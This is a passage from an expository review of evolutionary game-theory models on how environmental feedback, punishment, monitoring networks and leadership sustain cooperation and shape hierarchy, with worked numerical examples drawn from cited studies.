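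$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1-2n).$$

When the stock is more than half full, defectors spread and deplete it. Once it falls below half, cooperators do better than defectors, so they spread and restore the stock, and then defectors spread again. If $\theta = 2$, this cycle repeats forever around a point where one third of the population cooperates and the stock is half full.

With other payoffs, the cycles may grow or die out. Four payoff gaps determine which:

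- $a$: the defectors' advantage among defectors when the stock is full;
- $b$: the cooperators' advantage among cooperators when it is depleted;
- $c$: the cooperators' advantage among defectors when it is depleted;
- $d$: the defectors' advantage among cooperators when it is full.

The gaps $a$ and $b$ favour whichever type is already common, while $c$ and $d$ favour the rare type. If $ab > cd$, the cycles grow, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme before it switches. If $ab < cd$, the cycles shrink towards a steady state with some cooperators and a partly full stock. In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, $ab$ is 0.375 and $cd$ is 0.125, so the cycles grow. In another, $ab$ is 1.5 and $cd$ is 2.85, so they shrink. Growing cycles are riskier in a real population than in the equations, since the last few cooperators may die out by chance while the stock is depleted.

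Both outcomes assume that cooperating pays once the stock has run down. Weitz and colleagues also worked out what happens if it doesn't, or pays only in some company:

| Who gains by cooperating when the stock is depleted | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A partly full stock, or endless cycles |
| Only those who meet defectors | A partly full stock if the gain is large enough; otherwise a depleted stock with some cooperators |
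| Only those who meet cooperators | Collapse |
| Nobody | Collapse |

Collapse in the third row can follow a temporary recovery. Cooperators restore the stock, then defectors invade and deplete it again, and by then a lone cooperator gains nothing by cooperating. To avoid collapse, an individual surrounded by defectors has to do better by cooperating than by defecting. That may not be true in an exhausted fishery, where a crew that limits its catch only leaves more fish for the others.

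The cycles depend on a lag between use and depletion. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, removed the lag by making the environment depend only on the current share of cooperators. With the payoffs above, their equation is $dx/dt = x(1-x)(1-2x)$, and the population settles at half cooperators. Weitz and colleagues found that the speed of the feedback didn't change the type of outcome in their model, but it does matter in the wider class of models that Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) analysed in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, which includes resources that grow or decay on their own.

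Feedback can also let a strategy take over from a wider range of starting mixes. According to *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), when resources are fixed and plentiful, the success of a reputation-based strategy often depends on the starting mix. With feedback, that strategy becomes the only endpoint over a broad range of parameters. But willing cooperators can still exhaust a resource. Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, found that even well-adjusted punishment isn't enough unless cooperators also consider how fast the resource can regrow.

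### When defection leads to a poorer game

In these population models, no single agent has a noticeable effect on the stock. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) studies small groups that meet repeatedly and whose choices determine which game they play next. In the two-player version, a player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other player $b_1$ in the rich game or $b_2$ in the poor one. They play the rich game in the next round only if both cooperate in this one.

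Suppose $c = 1$, $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 1.2$, and both players use win-stay, lose-shift, which here means cooperating if both made the same move in the last round. Three rounds of cooperation in the rich game give each player 3. A player who defects once gets 2, then 0 while both defect, then 0.2 when they resume cooperation in the poor game, for a total of 2.2 before they return to the rich game. If the game were always rich, the third round would give 1 instead of 0.2, and the defector would also end up with 3. Defecting once therefore lowers a player's total by 0.8 if it degrades the game, but leaves it unchanged if the game is always rich. For patient players, the general condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium is $2b_1 - b_2 \geq 2c$.

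In simulations with these payoffs, players came to cooperate nearly all the time, though neither game produced much cooperation by itself. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated a four-player public goods game in which defection could lower the pot's multiplier from 1.6 to as little as 1. Cooperation reached 90% when a single defection cut the multiplier to 1 immediately, 77% when the multiplier fell gradually, and 68% when the fall was delayed. It reached only 15% when the multiplier was fixed at 1.6.

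Hilbe and colleagues compared all eight simple rules for moving players between a rich game and a poor one. Cooperation evolved only under the two rules in which mutual cooperation led to the rich game and mutual defection to the poor one. The threat of scarcity helped cooperation more than scarcity itself did, because players in the rich game had something to lose. Cooperation also did better when players could return to the rich game, but not too easily. When players meet only once, changing the game in response to their choices can't sustain cooperation if cooperators do worse than defectors in every game.

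Knowing the state of the resource can help or hinder cooperation. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2023), Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues found some games in which players cooperated only if they had precise information about that state, and others in which they cooperated most if they had none.

### Paying for every action

When agents must use their own energy to act, theft can leave them with too little to reproduce. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16,384 computer programs, each of which began as 32 random bytes. In each round, the simulation paired the programs and put each pair in a shared memory, where either program could overwrite the other. The programs had no built-in command for reproduction, so they had to evolve code that copied itself over a partner. Each program received 24 units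 of energy per round and used 1 for every instruction it ran. The program with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction. An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner but lost a fifth of it.

Self-copying programs emerged, and stealing stayed uncommon even with random partners and no memory of past encounters. "Cooperators" in this experiment are programs that copy themselves without stealing, but they still overwrite their partners, so they are hardly helpful.

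Stealing may have stayed uncommon partly because a thief that steals too much at each step runs out of energy before it finishes copying itself. Two programs with no savings have 48 units between them. If copying takes 11 steps and the thief steals $\delta$ units at each step, it uses up $11(1 + 0.2\delta)$ units, which exceeds 48 once $\delta$ is about 17. In one test, stealing dropped sharply when $\delta$ rose from 16 to 32. But running out of energy can't be the whole explanation, because in another test, where Jha and colleagues made stealing easier to evolve, thieves averaged 11% of the population when $\delta$ was 4 and 30% when it was 64.

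The timing of reproduction also matters. In a simpler model by Jha and colleagues, two agents met, and the one with more energy was more likely to replace the other with a copy of itself. Defectors took over when the odds of replacement depended on energy after the encounter, because they could immediately turn stolen energy into copies. With the same payoffs, cooperators took over when the odds depended on energy before the encounter.

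What evolved also depended on whose budget each instruction was deducted from. Normally it was the budget of the program that ran the instruction. Under an alternative rule, it was the budget of the program whose memory the instruction used. With stealing switched off, some programs under the alternative rule evolved to copy themselves using their partner's budget, by working from the partner's memory.

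Jha and colleagues then let neighbouring programs either steal or share energy, and let the program with more energy run first. With transfers fixed at 16 units, stealing spread widely when execution used the running program's energy, while sharing dominated when it used the memory owner's energy. Sharing had an extra advantage in this test because programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. A program above that limit could give some energy to a neighbour, collect free energy and later get back what it had given.

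With too little energy, programs starved before they could copy themselves, and with too much, they didn't need one another. Jha and colleagues chose 24 units to balance the two, so the main results describe moderate scarcity. When they spread energy unevenly, populations whose programs were paired at random got stuck with simple, low-energy programs, while populations whose programs interacted only with neighbours did much better.

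In another experiment, programs could earn energy by solving sums, either alone or jointly. Two joint solvers earned a reward of 6 each, and two solo solvers earned 5 each. When a solo solver was paired with a joint solver, the solo solver earned 7 and the joint solver earned 2. The programs came to favour the joint task despite the incentive to work alone, and they solved more tasks when free energy was scarcer.

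### Who bears the loss

Scarcity can help or hurt cooperation. It helps when the damage defectors do lowers their own payoff before they can use their gains to multiply or leave. A thief who spends resources robbing people with nothing loses in this way, as does a player whose defection leads to lower payoffs in the next round. An agent that can do well elsewhere can avoid the loss by ruining one stock of resources and moving on to the next. Scarcity can also make fighting worthwhile for agents that barely have enough to survive. In a video game called Gathering, learning agents attacked each other more when food was scarce.

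These mechanisms don't require a hierarchy. Defectors end up getting less from the resource themselves, so nobody has to spend effort watching or punishing them. But where the loss falls mainly on others, cooperation needs some other penalty for defection.

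## Punishing free riders, and why enforcement becomes flat or layered

Fining a free rider in a public goods game doesn't hurt the other contributors, whereas withholding contributions does. In a group of 100 where the pot is doubled and split equally, a member who contributes 1 gets back 0.02, so free riding saves 0.98. If each of the other 99 members takes 0.01 from a free rider, the free rider ends up with less than they would have by contributing. In a group of four, free riding saves only 0.5, but the other three have to take about 0.17 each to cancel the gain. So as long as everyone joins in, punishment gets easier as groups grow, while reciprocity gets harder.

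In experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, contributions fell from round to round when players couldn't fine each other and rose when they could, even when new groups formed every round. But fines use up resources. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, note that punishment often lowered players' overall income in early experiments, many of which ended after six or ten rounds. In longer games, cooperation becomes common and fines rare, unless players fine contributors, which some people do.

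### Punishment can enforce any behaviour

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson analysed "moralistic" strategies, whose users cooperate, punish those who don't, and punish those who fail to punish. Such a strategy is evolutionarily stable if the penalties are heavy enough, even if the behaviour it enforces benefits nobody.

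Suppose a village expects everyone to wear a heavy hat, which lowers the wearer's payoff by 1 and does no good. Anyone without a hat loses 3 in fines, and so does anyone who doesn't help to fine them. Helping lowers a villager's payoff by 0.1. Each villager does best to wear the hat and join in the fining, though they would all be better off without the custom. Punishment can therefore stabilize both cooperation and wasteful customs, a weakness it shares with the folk theorem.

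The custom is harder to maintain if villagers can leave. An agent's outside option is what it gets by leaving. A villager whose outside option is 0 won't stay for a payoff of –1.

### Punishing is itself a social dilemma

Villagers in this example punish because others fine them if they don't. Without that threat, their best choice is to wear the hat and let others do the fining. Someone who contributes but leaves the burden of punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Second-order free riders do better than punishers whenever there is anyone to punish, so they spread until too few punishers remain to deter ordinary free riders.

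Fining second-order free riders moves the problem up a level, because imposing those fines is costly too. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, argue that a slight tendency to copy the majority can end this regress. If nearly everyone cooperates, punishers only have to fine the occasional mistake, so they earn barely less than second-order free riders. Punishing people who fail to punish costs even less, since it is needed only when two mistakes coincide. At some level the cost is so small that the tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Punishment at that level then makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation.

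In this model, learners give a weight $\alpha$ to copying the majority and $1-\alpha$ to copying whoever does best. Without punishment, keeping cooperation common requires $\alpha$ above 0.5, which would prevent any new practice from spreading, however useful. If people make mistakes 1% of the time and a fine costs the punisher a third of what it takes from the target, an $\alpha$ of about 0.003 is enough to keep punishment common. But copying the majority preserves whatever behavior is already common, including not punishing.

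Local interaction can also remove second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish. In the grid simulation in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, they did well for a time by clustering together, but defectors then eliminated them and punishers became the large majority. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* notes that models can solve both free-rider problems together when another mechanism already favours cooperation, such as reputation, network structure or voluntary participation. Punishment therefore usually needs support from other mechanisms.

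### Waiting for a quorum

A lone punisher among free riders has to use its own resources to punish all of them. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), punishers avoid this by first checking how many others will join them. When a group forms, those willing to punish spend resources to send a signal. They punish only if enough of them have signalled, and otherwise they free ride like everyone else. In the main version of the model, doubling the number of punishers also halves the total resources they spend on punishing each free rider.

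In that version a group has 18 members and lasts 25 rounds on average. Contributing costs $c$, members fail to contribute 10% of the time even when they expect punishment, and fining a free rider without help costs $1.5c$. If each contribution is worth $4c$ to the group, a lone punisher would spend about $88c$ over the life of the group to gain about $65c$. With four punishers, each would spend about $7c$ for a similar gain.

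A member does better by punishing than by not punishing only when the group has exactly the required number of punishers, so that cooperation would collapse if one of them stopped. In a group with more punishers than that, any one of them would do better by stopping. The population therefore settles into a mixture in which only some members punish. Second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, can enter this mixture, but they replace members who contribute only after being fined, so the number of punishers stays about the same. Signalling a willingness to punish must also use enough resources to deter members who would send the signal and then not punish.

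If groups form at random, a population without punishers is also stable, because rare punishers seldom find a quorum and signaling lowers their fitness. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found that rare punishers could spread when group members had an average relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. They spread when a contribution was worth $4c$ and the quorum was two to four punishers, but not when a contribution was worth only $2c$. With a quorum of four, groups got about two thirds of the gains possible with larger quorums, but selection didn't raise the quorum further.

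This gives some support to the strong claim, since the population starts with almost no punishers. But no hierarchy forms, because the minority that does the enforcing acts by agreement and none of its members outranks another.

### Individual fines and a standing fund

Sigmund and colleagues compare peer punishment, in which individuals fine free riders after the game, with pool punishment, in which players pay into a punishment fund before it. They liken paying into the fund to paying towards a police force. The fund costs money even when nobody breaks the rules.

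In the simulations, five players at a time can join a public goods game or stay out and earn 1. Each contribution of 1 becomes 3, which the other participants share. A peer punisher gives up 0.7 to take 0.7 from each free rider. A member of the fund gives up 0.7 in advance, which also takes 0.7 from each free rider. The table shows what a rare newcomer earns when everyone else uses one of these systems.

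| | Peer punishers | A fund that fines only free riders | A fund that also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing members** | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Newcomer who free rides** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Newcomer who contributes but doesn't pay for punishment** | 2 | 2 | –0.8 |
| **Newcomer who stays out** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fund that fines only free riders is unstable, because contributors who don't pay into it earn 2 instead of 1.3. In the long run, fund members dominated the population only one seventh of the time. When the fund also fined non-payers, its members dominated permanently.

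When no one free rides, peer punishers do only as well as second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish. The number of second-order free riders can therefore drift upwards until free riding becomes profitable again. This takes a long time in a large population, and with 92 players, peer punishers dominated 94% of the time. Fining second-order free riders hardly helped peer punishers, because nobody can tell who would refuse to punish when there is no one to punish. Payments into a punishment fund are visible beforehand, so players can tell who hasn't paid even when no one free rides.

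When a punishment fund competed with peer punishment, the fund became dominant if it fined everyone who didn't pay into it. Otherwise, peer punishment did. The fund's dominance reduced average income from 2 to 1.3. In laboratory experiments, people also increasingly chose a fund when it could fine non-payers.

These long-run shares apply when players always copy whoever earns more and rarely switch strategies at random. When players switched at random about 1% of the time, cooperation under peer punishment collapsed and most players stayed out.

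Neither system could get started unless players were free to stay out. Boyd and Mathew (2007) explain why in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*. Free riders earn nothing from one another, so a player who stays out earns more than they do, and staying out spreads. Once nearly everyone stays out, two punishers who happen to meet can cooperate with no free riders to fine. They earn more than the players who stay out, who then start to copy them. When Sigmund and colleagues made the game compulsory, free riders took over. This limits where the result applies, because people can't easily opt out of sharing a river or an atmosphere.

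The fund resembles an institution, but the model leaves out who collects the money and who controls the collectors. Members could take turns collecting, so a standing fund needn't create an enforcement hierarchy.

### Who should watch whom

*Constraints on cooperation shape hierarchical versus distributed structure in human groups* (Zefferman, 2023) examines which pattern of monitoring sustains cooperation most efficiently. Its model represents each monitoring duty as an arrow from one member to another and allows any pattern of arrows, from everyone watching everyone to a chain of command.

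Each of $N$ members owes a total of $c_t$, which covers monitoring, fines and contributions to the public good. Watching one other member uses $1/m$ units, so monitoring takes fewer units when $m$ is higher. A member who watches others also keeps $c_p$ in reserve for fines, and each unit used on a fine takes $p$ units from the free rider. Whatever remains goes into the public good, including the reserve if there is nobody to fine. The public good multiplies each member's contribution by $b$, and the other $N-1$ members share the result.

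A free rider saves $c_t$. Each of the free rider's monitors then spends the reserve on a fine, which takes $p\,c_p$. The reserve also no longer goes into the public good, so the free rider loses a share worth $b\,c_p/(N-1)$. For these losses to at least cancel the saving, the number of monitors each member needs is

$$\left\lceil \frac{c_t}{c_p\left(p + \frac{b}{N-1}\right)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A monitor has $c_t - c_p$ left to spend on watching, so each member can watch at most

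$$\lfloor m(c_t - c_p) \rfloor$$

others, rounded down. This is the member's span of control, the number of others that one member directly supervises.

Cooperation must also pay for its own policing. With $K$ arrows in total, monitoring uses up $K/m$ of the group's contributions, and only $Nc_t - K/m$ reaches the public good. The group does better than if everyone free rode when

$$b > \frac{N c_t}{N c_t - K/m}.$$

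The most efficient networks give each member exactly as many monitors as needed, so $K$ is $N$ times that number.

### A flat group and a layered one

In this example, a group of six has $c_t = 1$, $c_p = 0.25$ and $b = 2$. In one case punishing takes a lot of resources and monitoring takes few, and in the other it is the reverse.

| | $p = 0.4$, $m = 14$ | $p = 4$, $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitors each member needs** | $1/(0.25 \times 0.8) = 5$ | $1/(0.25 \times 4.4) = 0.91$, so 1 |
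| **Others each member can watch** | 10, but there are only 5 | 2 |
| **Arrows in total** | 30 | 6 |
| **Smallest $b$ that covers monitoring** | just over 1.56 | just over 1.5 |
| **Average payoff** | 0.29 | 0.33 |

In the first case, everyone must watch everyone else, because each fine takes so little from a free rider that only fines from all five others can deter free riding.

In the second case, one monitor per member is enough. In a group of six members, A to F, A supervises B and C, B supervises D, and C supervises E and F. This is an ordinary organisation chart, except that A needs a monitor too, so B also watches A. Half the members, D, E and F, do no enforcing. Zefferman scores networks from 0 (completely flat) to 1 (a perfect tree), based on how few arrows they have and how rarely two members can each reach the other by following them. By this measure, the first network scores 0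 and the second about 0.87.

How much a member loses by punishing thus determines how many monitors each member needs, and how much it loses by monitoring determines how many layers a tree needs. If $m$ rises from 3 to 7 in the second case, A can supervise all five others, and one of them watches A. If $m$ falls to 2.5, no member can watch more than one other, and the only efficient arrangement is a ring, which Zefferman considers impractical.

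The layered arrangement also extends more easily to larger groups. With $p = 4$ and $m = 3$, one monitor per member is enough at any size, and the public good makes up for the resources spent on monitoring as long as $b$ is above 1.5. With $p = 0.4$ and $m = 14$, cooperation is worthwhile only in groups of up to eight. In a group of nine, each member would need seven monitors, and monitoring would use up half of all contributions. Doubling the other half would only just return what members put in. A large flat group would need monitoring that uses fewer resources.

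Zefferman illustrates flat and layered enforcement with real organisations. Turkana herders in East Africa go on dangerous cattle raids, in which a man who hangs back is safer and can still bring home cattle. Other raiders of a similar age watch him and punish him together, by beating him, shunning him or taking livestock. Larger raids often have leaders who plan strategy but cannot coerce the others. Industrial armies instead have each superior watch and discipline subordinates. Wikipedia is large and mostly flat, which Zefferman attributes to its public log of every edit. Its community bans accounts by consensus, though a small board handles disputes and prominent cases.

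These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Zefferman didn't measure $m$ or $p$ for any of them. Armies may also have layers for reasons other than enforcement, such as making decisions faster. The historical evidence is ambiguous too. Zefferman suggests that spears and other ranged weapons made punishment easier, which in the model favours hierarchy. But the same weapons may have helped ordinary members of early human groups get rid of dominant bullies.

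### What could undo the efficient network

Zefferman selects the most efficient equilibrium, but universal free riding is also a Nash equilibrium in every network here, because a lone contributor loses $c_t$ and gets nothing back. The model doesn't describe how a group would move from one equilibrium to the other. Zefferman assumes that efficient groups prevail through competition, imitation or deliberate design. Competition wouldn't work for climate agreements, for example, because countries outside an agreement benefit from its emission cuts as much as its members do.

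The model also assumes that fines are a real loss to whoever pays them, which may not be true for artificial agents. Monitors in the model have no reason to neglect their duties, because watching others counts towards the $c_t$ they owe. Zefferman warns that members who contribute but don't punish could invade the efficient networks, since these have no more monitors than they need.

In both six-member examples, one member who stops punishing can make free riding worthwhile for others. In the flat group, each of the other five is left with only four active monitors. They would then lose 0.8 to punishment by free riding but save 1, so all five are tempted. In the layered group, the damage depends on who stops. If C does, only E and F can free ride safely. If A does, B and C can, and once they also stop punishing, nobody is left to deter anyone. Extra monitors would protect either group, but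 each uses resources that would otherwise go into the public good.

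## Leaders who reduce the cost of deciding

Before a group can punish anyone for breaking a rule, its members have to agree on the rule. Farmers who share a canal, for example, must settle how much water each may take and what happens to someone who takes more. Arguing about this takes time they could spend farming, and larger groups usually need more of it. If giving a few members most of the influence over decisions shortens the argument, everyone, including those with little say, may gain from the hierarchy.

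### Why larger groups find it harder to agree

Archaeologists call this growing difficulty "scalar stress". In *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*, Gregory Johnson measured it by the number of pairs of people who might need to talk to each other. A group of $n$ has $(n^2-n)/2$ pairs, so doubling a group from 6 to 12 raises the number from 15 to 66. In the experiments Johnson reviewed, leaders emerged most often in groups of about six. Larger groups without leaders agreed less, and their members were less satisfied with the group's performance. Groups of five or fewer sometimes did better without a leader.

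Johnson found a similar pattern among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four serious disputes a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 had about one every two weeks. The larger camp had roughly two and a half times as many people and seven times as many disputes, which is close to the increase in the number of pairs of people. But these are rough figures from only three camps.

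Instead of appointing a leader, a group can split or decide in stages. In the second case, each family agrees internally before the families try to agree with one another. Johnson calls this a "sequential hierarchy", though nobody in it needs to outrank anyone else. Large !Kung camps consisted of three or four extended families, so few parties had to agree at the final stage. *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression* (Alberti, 2014) cites a contrast between two South American peoples. Yanomama villages split when they grew beyond about 200 people, whereas Kayapó villages, which had nested subgroups, reached 600 to 800.

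Alberti also used records of splits among the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, to estimate that scalar stress becomes critical at about 127 people. This figure is less informative than it looks because the data compare colonies about to split with newly split ones, which are about half the size. The method was therefore bound to find a threshold between those two sizes.

### How unequal influence saves time

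Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, modelled the discussion itself. Each member starts with a random opinion between 0 and 1, such as a preferred site for a dam, and has a level of influence $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1. At each step one member speaks to 30 random others. Members with more influence speak more often, in proportion to $\alpha^4$. A listener $v$ then moves towards the speaker $u$:

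$$x_v' = x_v + (\alpha_u - \alpha_v)(x_u - x_v).$$

The first bracket is never less than 0.01, so every speaker has some effect. Discussion ends when the standard deviation of opinions falls below 0.05.

Suppose the speaker's opinion is 0.8 and the listener's is 0.2. If they have equal influence, the listener's opinion moves to only 0.206. If the speaker is a leader with an influence of 0.75 and the listener is a follower with an influence of 0.25, the listener's opinion moves to 0.5. By a rough calculation, a group of 100 equals needs about 600 speeches to agree, and a group of 1,000 needs about 6,000. With one such leader, the group of 100 would need only a few dozen speeches, and the leader would make 45% of them.

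In simulations by Perret and colleagues, larger groups took longer to agree, but the time grew more slowly with group size when there were one or a few leaders. The leaders in the model know no more than anyone else. They save time by talking more, persuading more and giving way less. A group with several strong leaders can take longer to agree than a group with one, because each leader pulls followers towards a different opinion and is slow to yield to the others.

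This doesn't explain why anyone would be a follower. In the second half of the study, groups use their decisions to carry out a joint task, and members whose original opinions are closest to the decision get a larger share of what the group produces. Influential members therefore tend to have more offspring than followers in the same group, which favours leaders. But groups with few leaders spend less time deciding, produce more and grow larger. They also send out more migrants, most of whom are followers. Leading is also risky, since a stubborn leader who loses the argument can end up with less than a follower.

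In the simulations, the balance between these pressures usually produced a few leaders and many followers. Hierarchy disappeared when influence brought too large a share of the product, when each speaker could reach many listeners, or when delay did little harm. It also disappeared under moderate time pressure if most offspring left their parents' group, because followers' children then gained little from that group's growth.

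### Groups that make their own rules

Powers, Perret and Currie (2023), in *Playing the political game*, put this kind of discussion into a model where the decision is about punishment. The population lives on 50 patches of land. Asocial individuals take no part in making rules or producing the public good. Social individuals do help make the rules, and are either cooperators, who contribute to the public good, or defectors, who don't. Each generation goes through the same steps:

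1. The social members of each patch talk until they agree on $p$, the share of the public good that will pay for monitoring and punishing defectors.
2. Each cooperator produces 0.9 units of the public good. The share $p$ pays for enforcement, and the rest goes into technology, such as irrigation, that lets the patch support more social individuals.
3. Everyone reproduces and dies. Each of the offspring moves to a random patch with probability 0.1.

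Offspring inherit their parent's type, preferred value of $p$ and influence, with occasional mutations. A follower who gives way in the discussion still passes on its original preference.

An asocial individual has a maximum growth rate of 2. If a patch has $n_c$ cooperators and $n_d$ defectors, the rates for social individuals are

$$\text{cooperator: } 2 - \iota - 0.1, \qquad \text{defector: } 2 - \iota - \frac{0.9\,p\,n_c}{n_d}.$$

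Here $\iota$ is the loss from negotiating, 0.01 per speech, and 0.1 is what a cooperator loses by contributing. Ninety speeches would reduce a cooperator's rate to 1, which is too low for the group to replace itself.

Crowding then reduces these rates. It depends on the carrying capacity, roughly the number of individuals a patch can support. This is 20 for asocial individuals, while for social ones it is

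$$K_s = 20 + 300\left[1 - e^{-0.0075\,(1-p)\,0.9\,n_c}\right].$$

If a group spends 15% of its public good on enforcement, 20 cooperators raise the capacity to about 53, and 100 raise it to about 151. At that level of spending, defectors do worse than cooperators as long as they make up less than 57% of the social members. A group with no defectors would grow faster if it spent nothing on enforcement, but defectors could then invade it. In the simulations, this caused occasional bursts of defection, after which migrants from more successful groups brought back a preference for punishment.

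Every simulation started with only asocial individuals, whose influence and preferences were random. Powers and colleagues compared the standard model with one in which everyone had the same influence and mutation couldn't change it. The table gives averages over 50,000 generations and ten runs.

| | Influence can evolve | Influence is always equal |
|---|---|---|
| **Average group size** | 147 | 28 |
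| **Share of cooperators** | 91% | 14% |

This supports the strong claim more than most results on hierarchy do, since the population begins with neither cooperation nor leaders. But the result depends on how hard it is to agree:

| Difficulty of agreement | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Members accept a rule while their opinions still differ widely | Large cooperative groups without a hierarchy |
| Opinions must come fairly close | Large cooperative groups with leaders |
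| Opinions must become almost identical | Too little punishment to sustain cooperation |

In the last case, even small groups lose a lot of time to negotiation, so social individuals take longer to get established. Long discussions also bring the final rule closer to what a few leaders want. Followers' preferences then have little effect on the rule, so selection no longer keeps those preferences near a workable one. Since most migrants are followers, good rules stop spreading between groups. Hierarchy therefore saves time but can prevent a population from settling on rules that work.

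Changing how much groups lose by spending time talking has similar effects. If they lose nothing, large cooperative groups evolve without leaders, and if they lose too much, groups can't sustain rules at all.

### Large groups without leaders

The model extends Powers and Lehmann's (2013) *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, in which the rule was the average of members' preferences and the loss from negotiating was the same in a group of any size. Groups still grew from 20 to about 200, or to 1,000 when technology could support more people. Letting one member set the rule did not qualitatively change the results. Groups in the later model therefore need leaders because of the time it takes to reach consensus. A group that could settle its rules by a quick vote might not need leaders.

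In the earlier model, groups came to spend 10 to 20% of the public good on enforcement, though Powers and colleagues later gave the figure as about 15 to 20%. In both models, monitors are paid out of the public good, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem. Real communities sometimes do this. In Spain's *huerta* irrigation systems, farmers chose monitors from among themselves, who could keep a third of the fine from any rule-breaker they caught.

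Both models also need many groups. When the 2013 simulations had only one well-mixed group, cooperation didn't last. Someone who preferred a better rule could improve the group's rule slightly, but everyone else in the group gained just as much, so selection didn't favour that preference. When there were many groups, the groups with better rules grew larger and sent out more migrants who shared their preferences, and groups did not need to fight or destroy one another for this to happen.

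### When voluntary leadership becomes despotic

In *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, Powers and Lehmann (2014) examined why people who follow a leader because they benefit might be unable to stop when they no longer benefit. In their model, individuals who want a leader live on the same patches as individuals who don't. Each kind tries to produce a surplus through a joint project, such as an irrigation system, and the chance of success falls as its group grows. In one example, a group of $n$ individuals succeeds with probability $e^{-0.1n}$ without a leader and $e^{-0.01n}$ with one, so a group of 20 succeeds 14% of the time without a leader and 82% with one.

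The leader keeps part of the surplus and so has more offspring. The rest of the surplus lets the patch support more of the leader's group. A follower's offspring leave if the leader takes more than they will tolerate, but some die on the way to another patch.

Followers can do better than leaderless individuals even if the leader keeps a large share, because they produce a surplus much more often. In the example, a preference for leaders spread through a population that began without one. Groups had levelled off at about 40 members without leaders and grew to about 80 with them. When leaders improved the chance of success only slightly, the population stayed leaderless.

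Population growth then made hierarchy hard to reverse. Followers and leaderless individuals compete for the same land, so a large group with a leader crowds out anyone nearby who tries to live without one. When Powers and Lehmann limited how much a surplus could increase the population, hierarchy still appeared but didn't last.

The share of the surplus that leaders kept depended on how dangerous it was for followers to leave. When leaving was safe, followers evolved to leave greedy leaders, and leaders evolved to share most of the surplus. When many migrants died, followers who tolerated greedier leaders had more surviving offspring, and leaders kept more. Followers in this model "accept" despotism only in the sense that selection favors those who tolerate it.

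A simple calculation shows how the two changes combine. Suppose a follower's part of the surplus is worth $v$ before the leader takes a share $s$, and the follower's outside option is worth $o$. Staying is worthwhile if $(1-s)v \geq o$, so the most the leader can take is

$$s = 1 - \frac{o}{v}.$$

If each person gets a surplus of 100 without a leader and 180 with one, the leader can take up to 44% before followers would do better on their own. If population growth then makes it harder to live without a leader, and the surplus from doing so falls to 60, the leader can take up to 67%. At that rate followers keep 60, which is less than they had before the leader, but none of them would gain by leaving.

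Competition between leaders can lower this limit. Suppose a neighbouring leader takes only 20%, leaving each follower with 144, and moving there uses up 30. The outside option is then 114, so the first leader can take at most 37%. If moving uses up 100, the neighbour's offer is worth only 44 and no longer limits what the first leader can take in either case. A choice of leaders therefore protects followers only if they can move between them without losing much.

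### Paying a supervisor

Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) reached a similar conclusion about hierarchical enforcement in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*. In their model, members of a public goods game can pay one person a share of what they produce to monitor them and punish free riders. One supervisor can monitor 20 people with 20 checks, while 20 people monitoring one another need 380. Efficient monitoring networks can also have layers, but Hooper and colleagues add a price for supervision and work out who sets it.

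Each of $n$ members loses $c$ by contributing and produces $b$, and the leader uses $c_m$ to watch each of them. If everyone contributes and willingly gives the leader a share $t$ of what they produce, the leader gains when $t$ is above $c_m/b$, and the members gain when $t$ is below $1-c/b$. These gains are relative to a group where nobody cooperates and everyone gets 0. With $b=2$, $c=1$ and $c_m=0.05$, both the leader and the members gain at any share between 2.5% and 50%.

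Where the share settles depends on how easily members can replace the leader. If several equally able people are willing to lead, they undercut one another until leading pays no better than following, which happens at

$$t = \frac{b-c+c_m n}{b(n+1)}.$$

In a group of 20, this share is about 4.8%, and the leader and each member get about 0.9 per round. If nobody else can lead, the share can rise to almost 50%, which gives the leader nearly 19 per round and the members almost nothing. In an intermediate case, where replacing the leader would reduce each member's payoff by the equivalent of 0.2 per round, the leader can take almost 0.2 more from each of them. This raises the leader's payoff from 0.9 to about 4.9.

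The same useful service from a leader can come with near-equality or extreme inequality. Hooper and colleagues found that supervised cooperation lasted in much larger groups than mutual monitoring. But a large group's need for a supervisor doesn't entitle the supervisor to a large share. With competition, the leader's share in the example falls as the group grows, because more people split the cost of paying the leader.

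### What the archaeological evidence confirms

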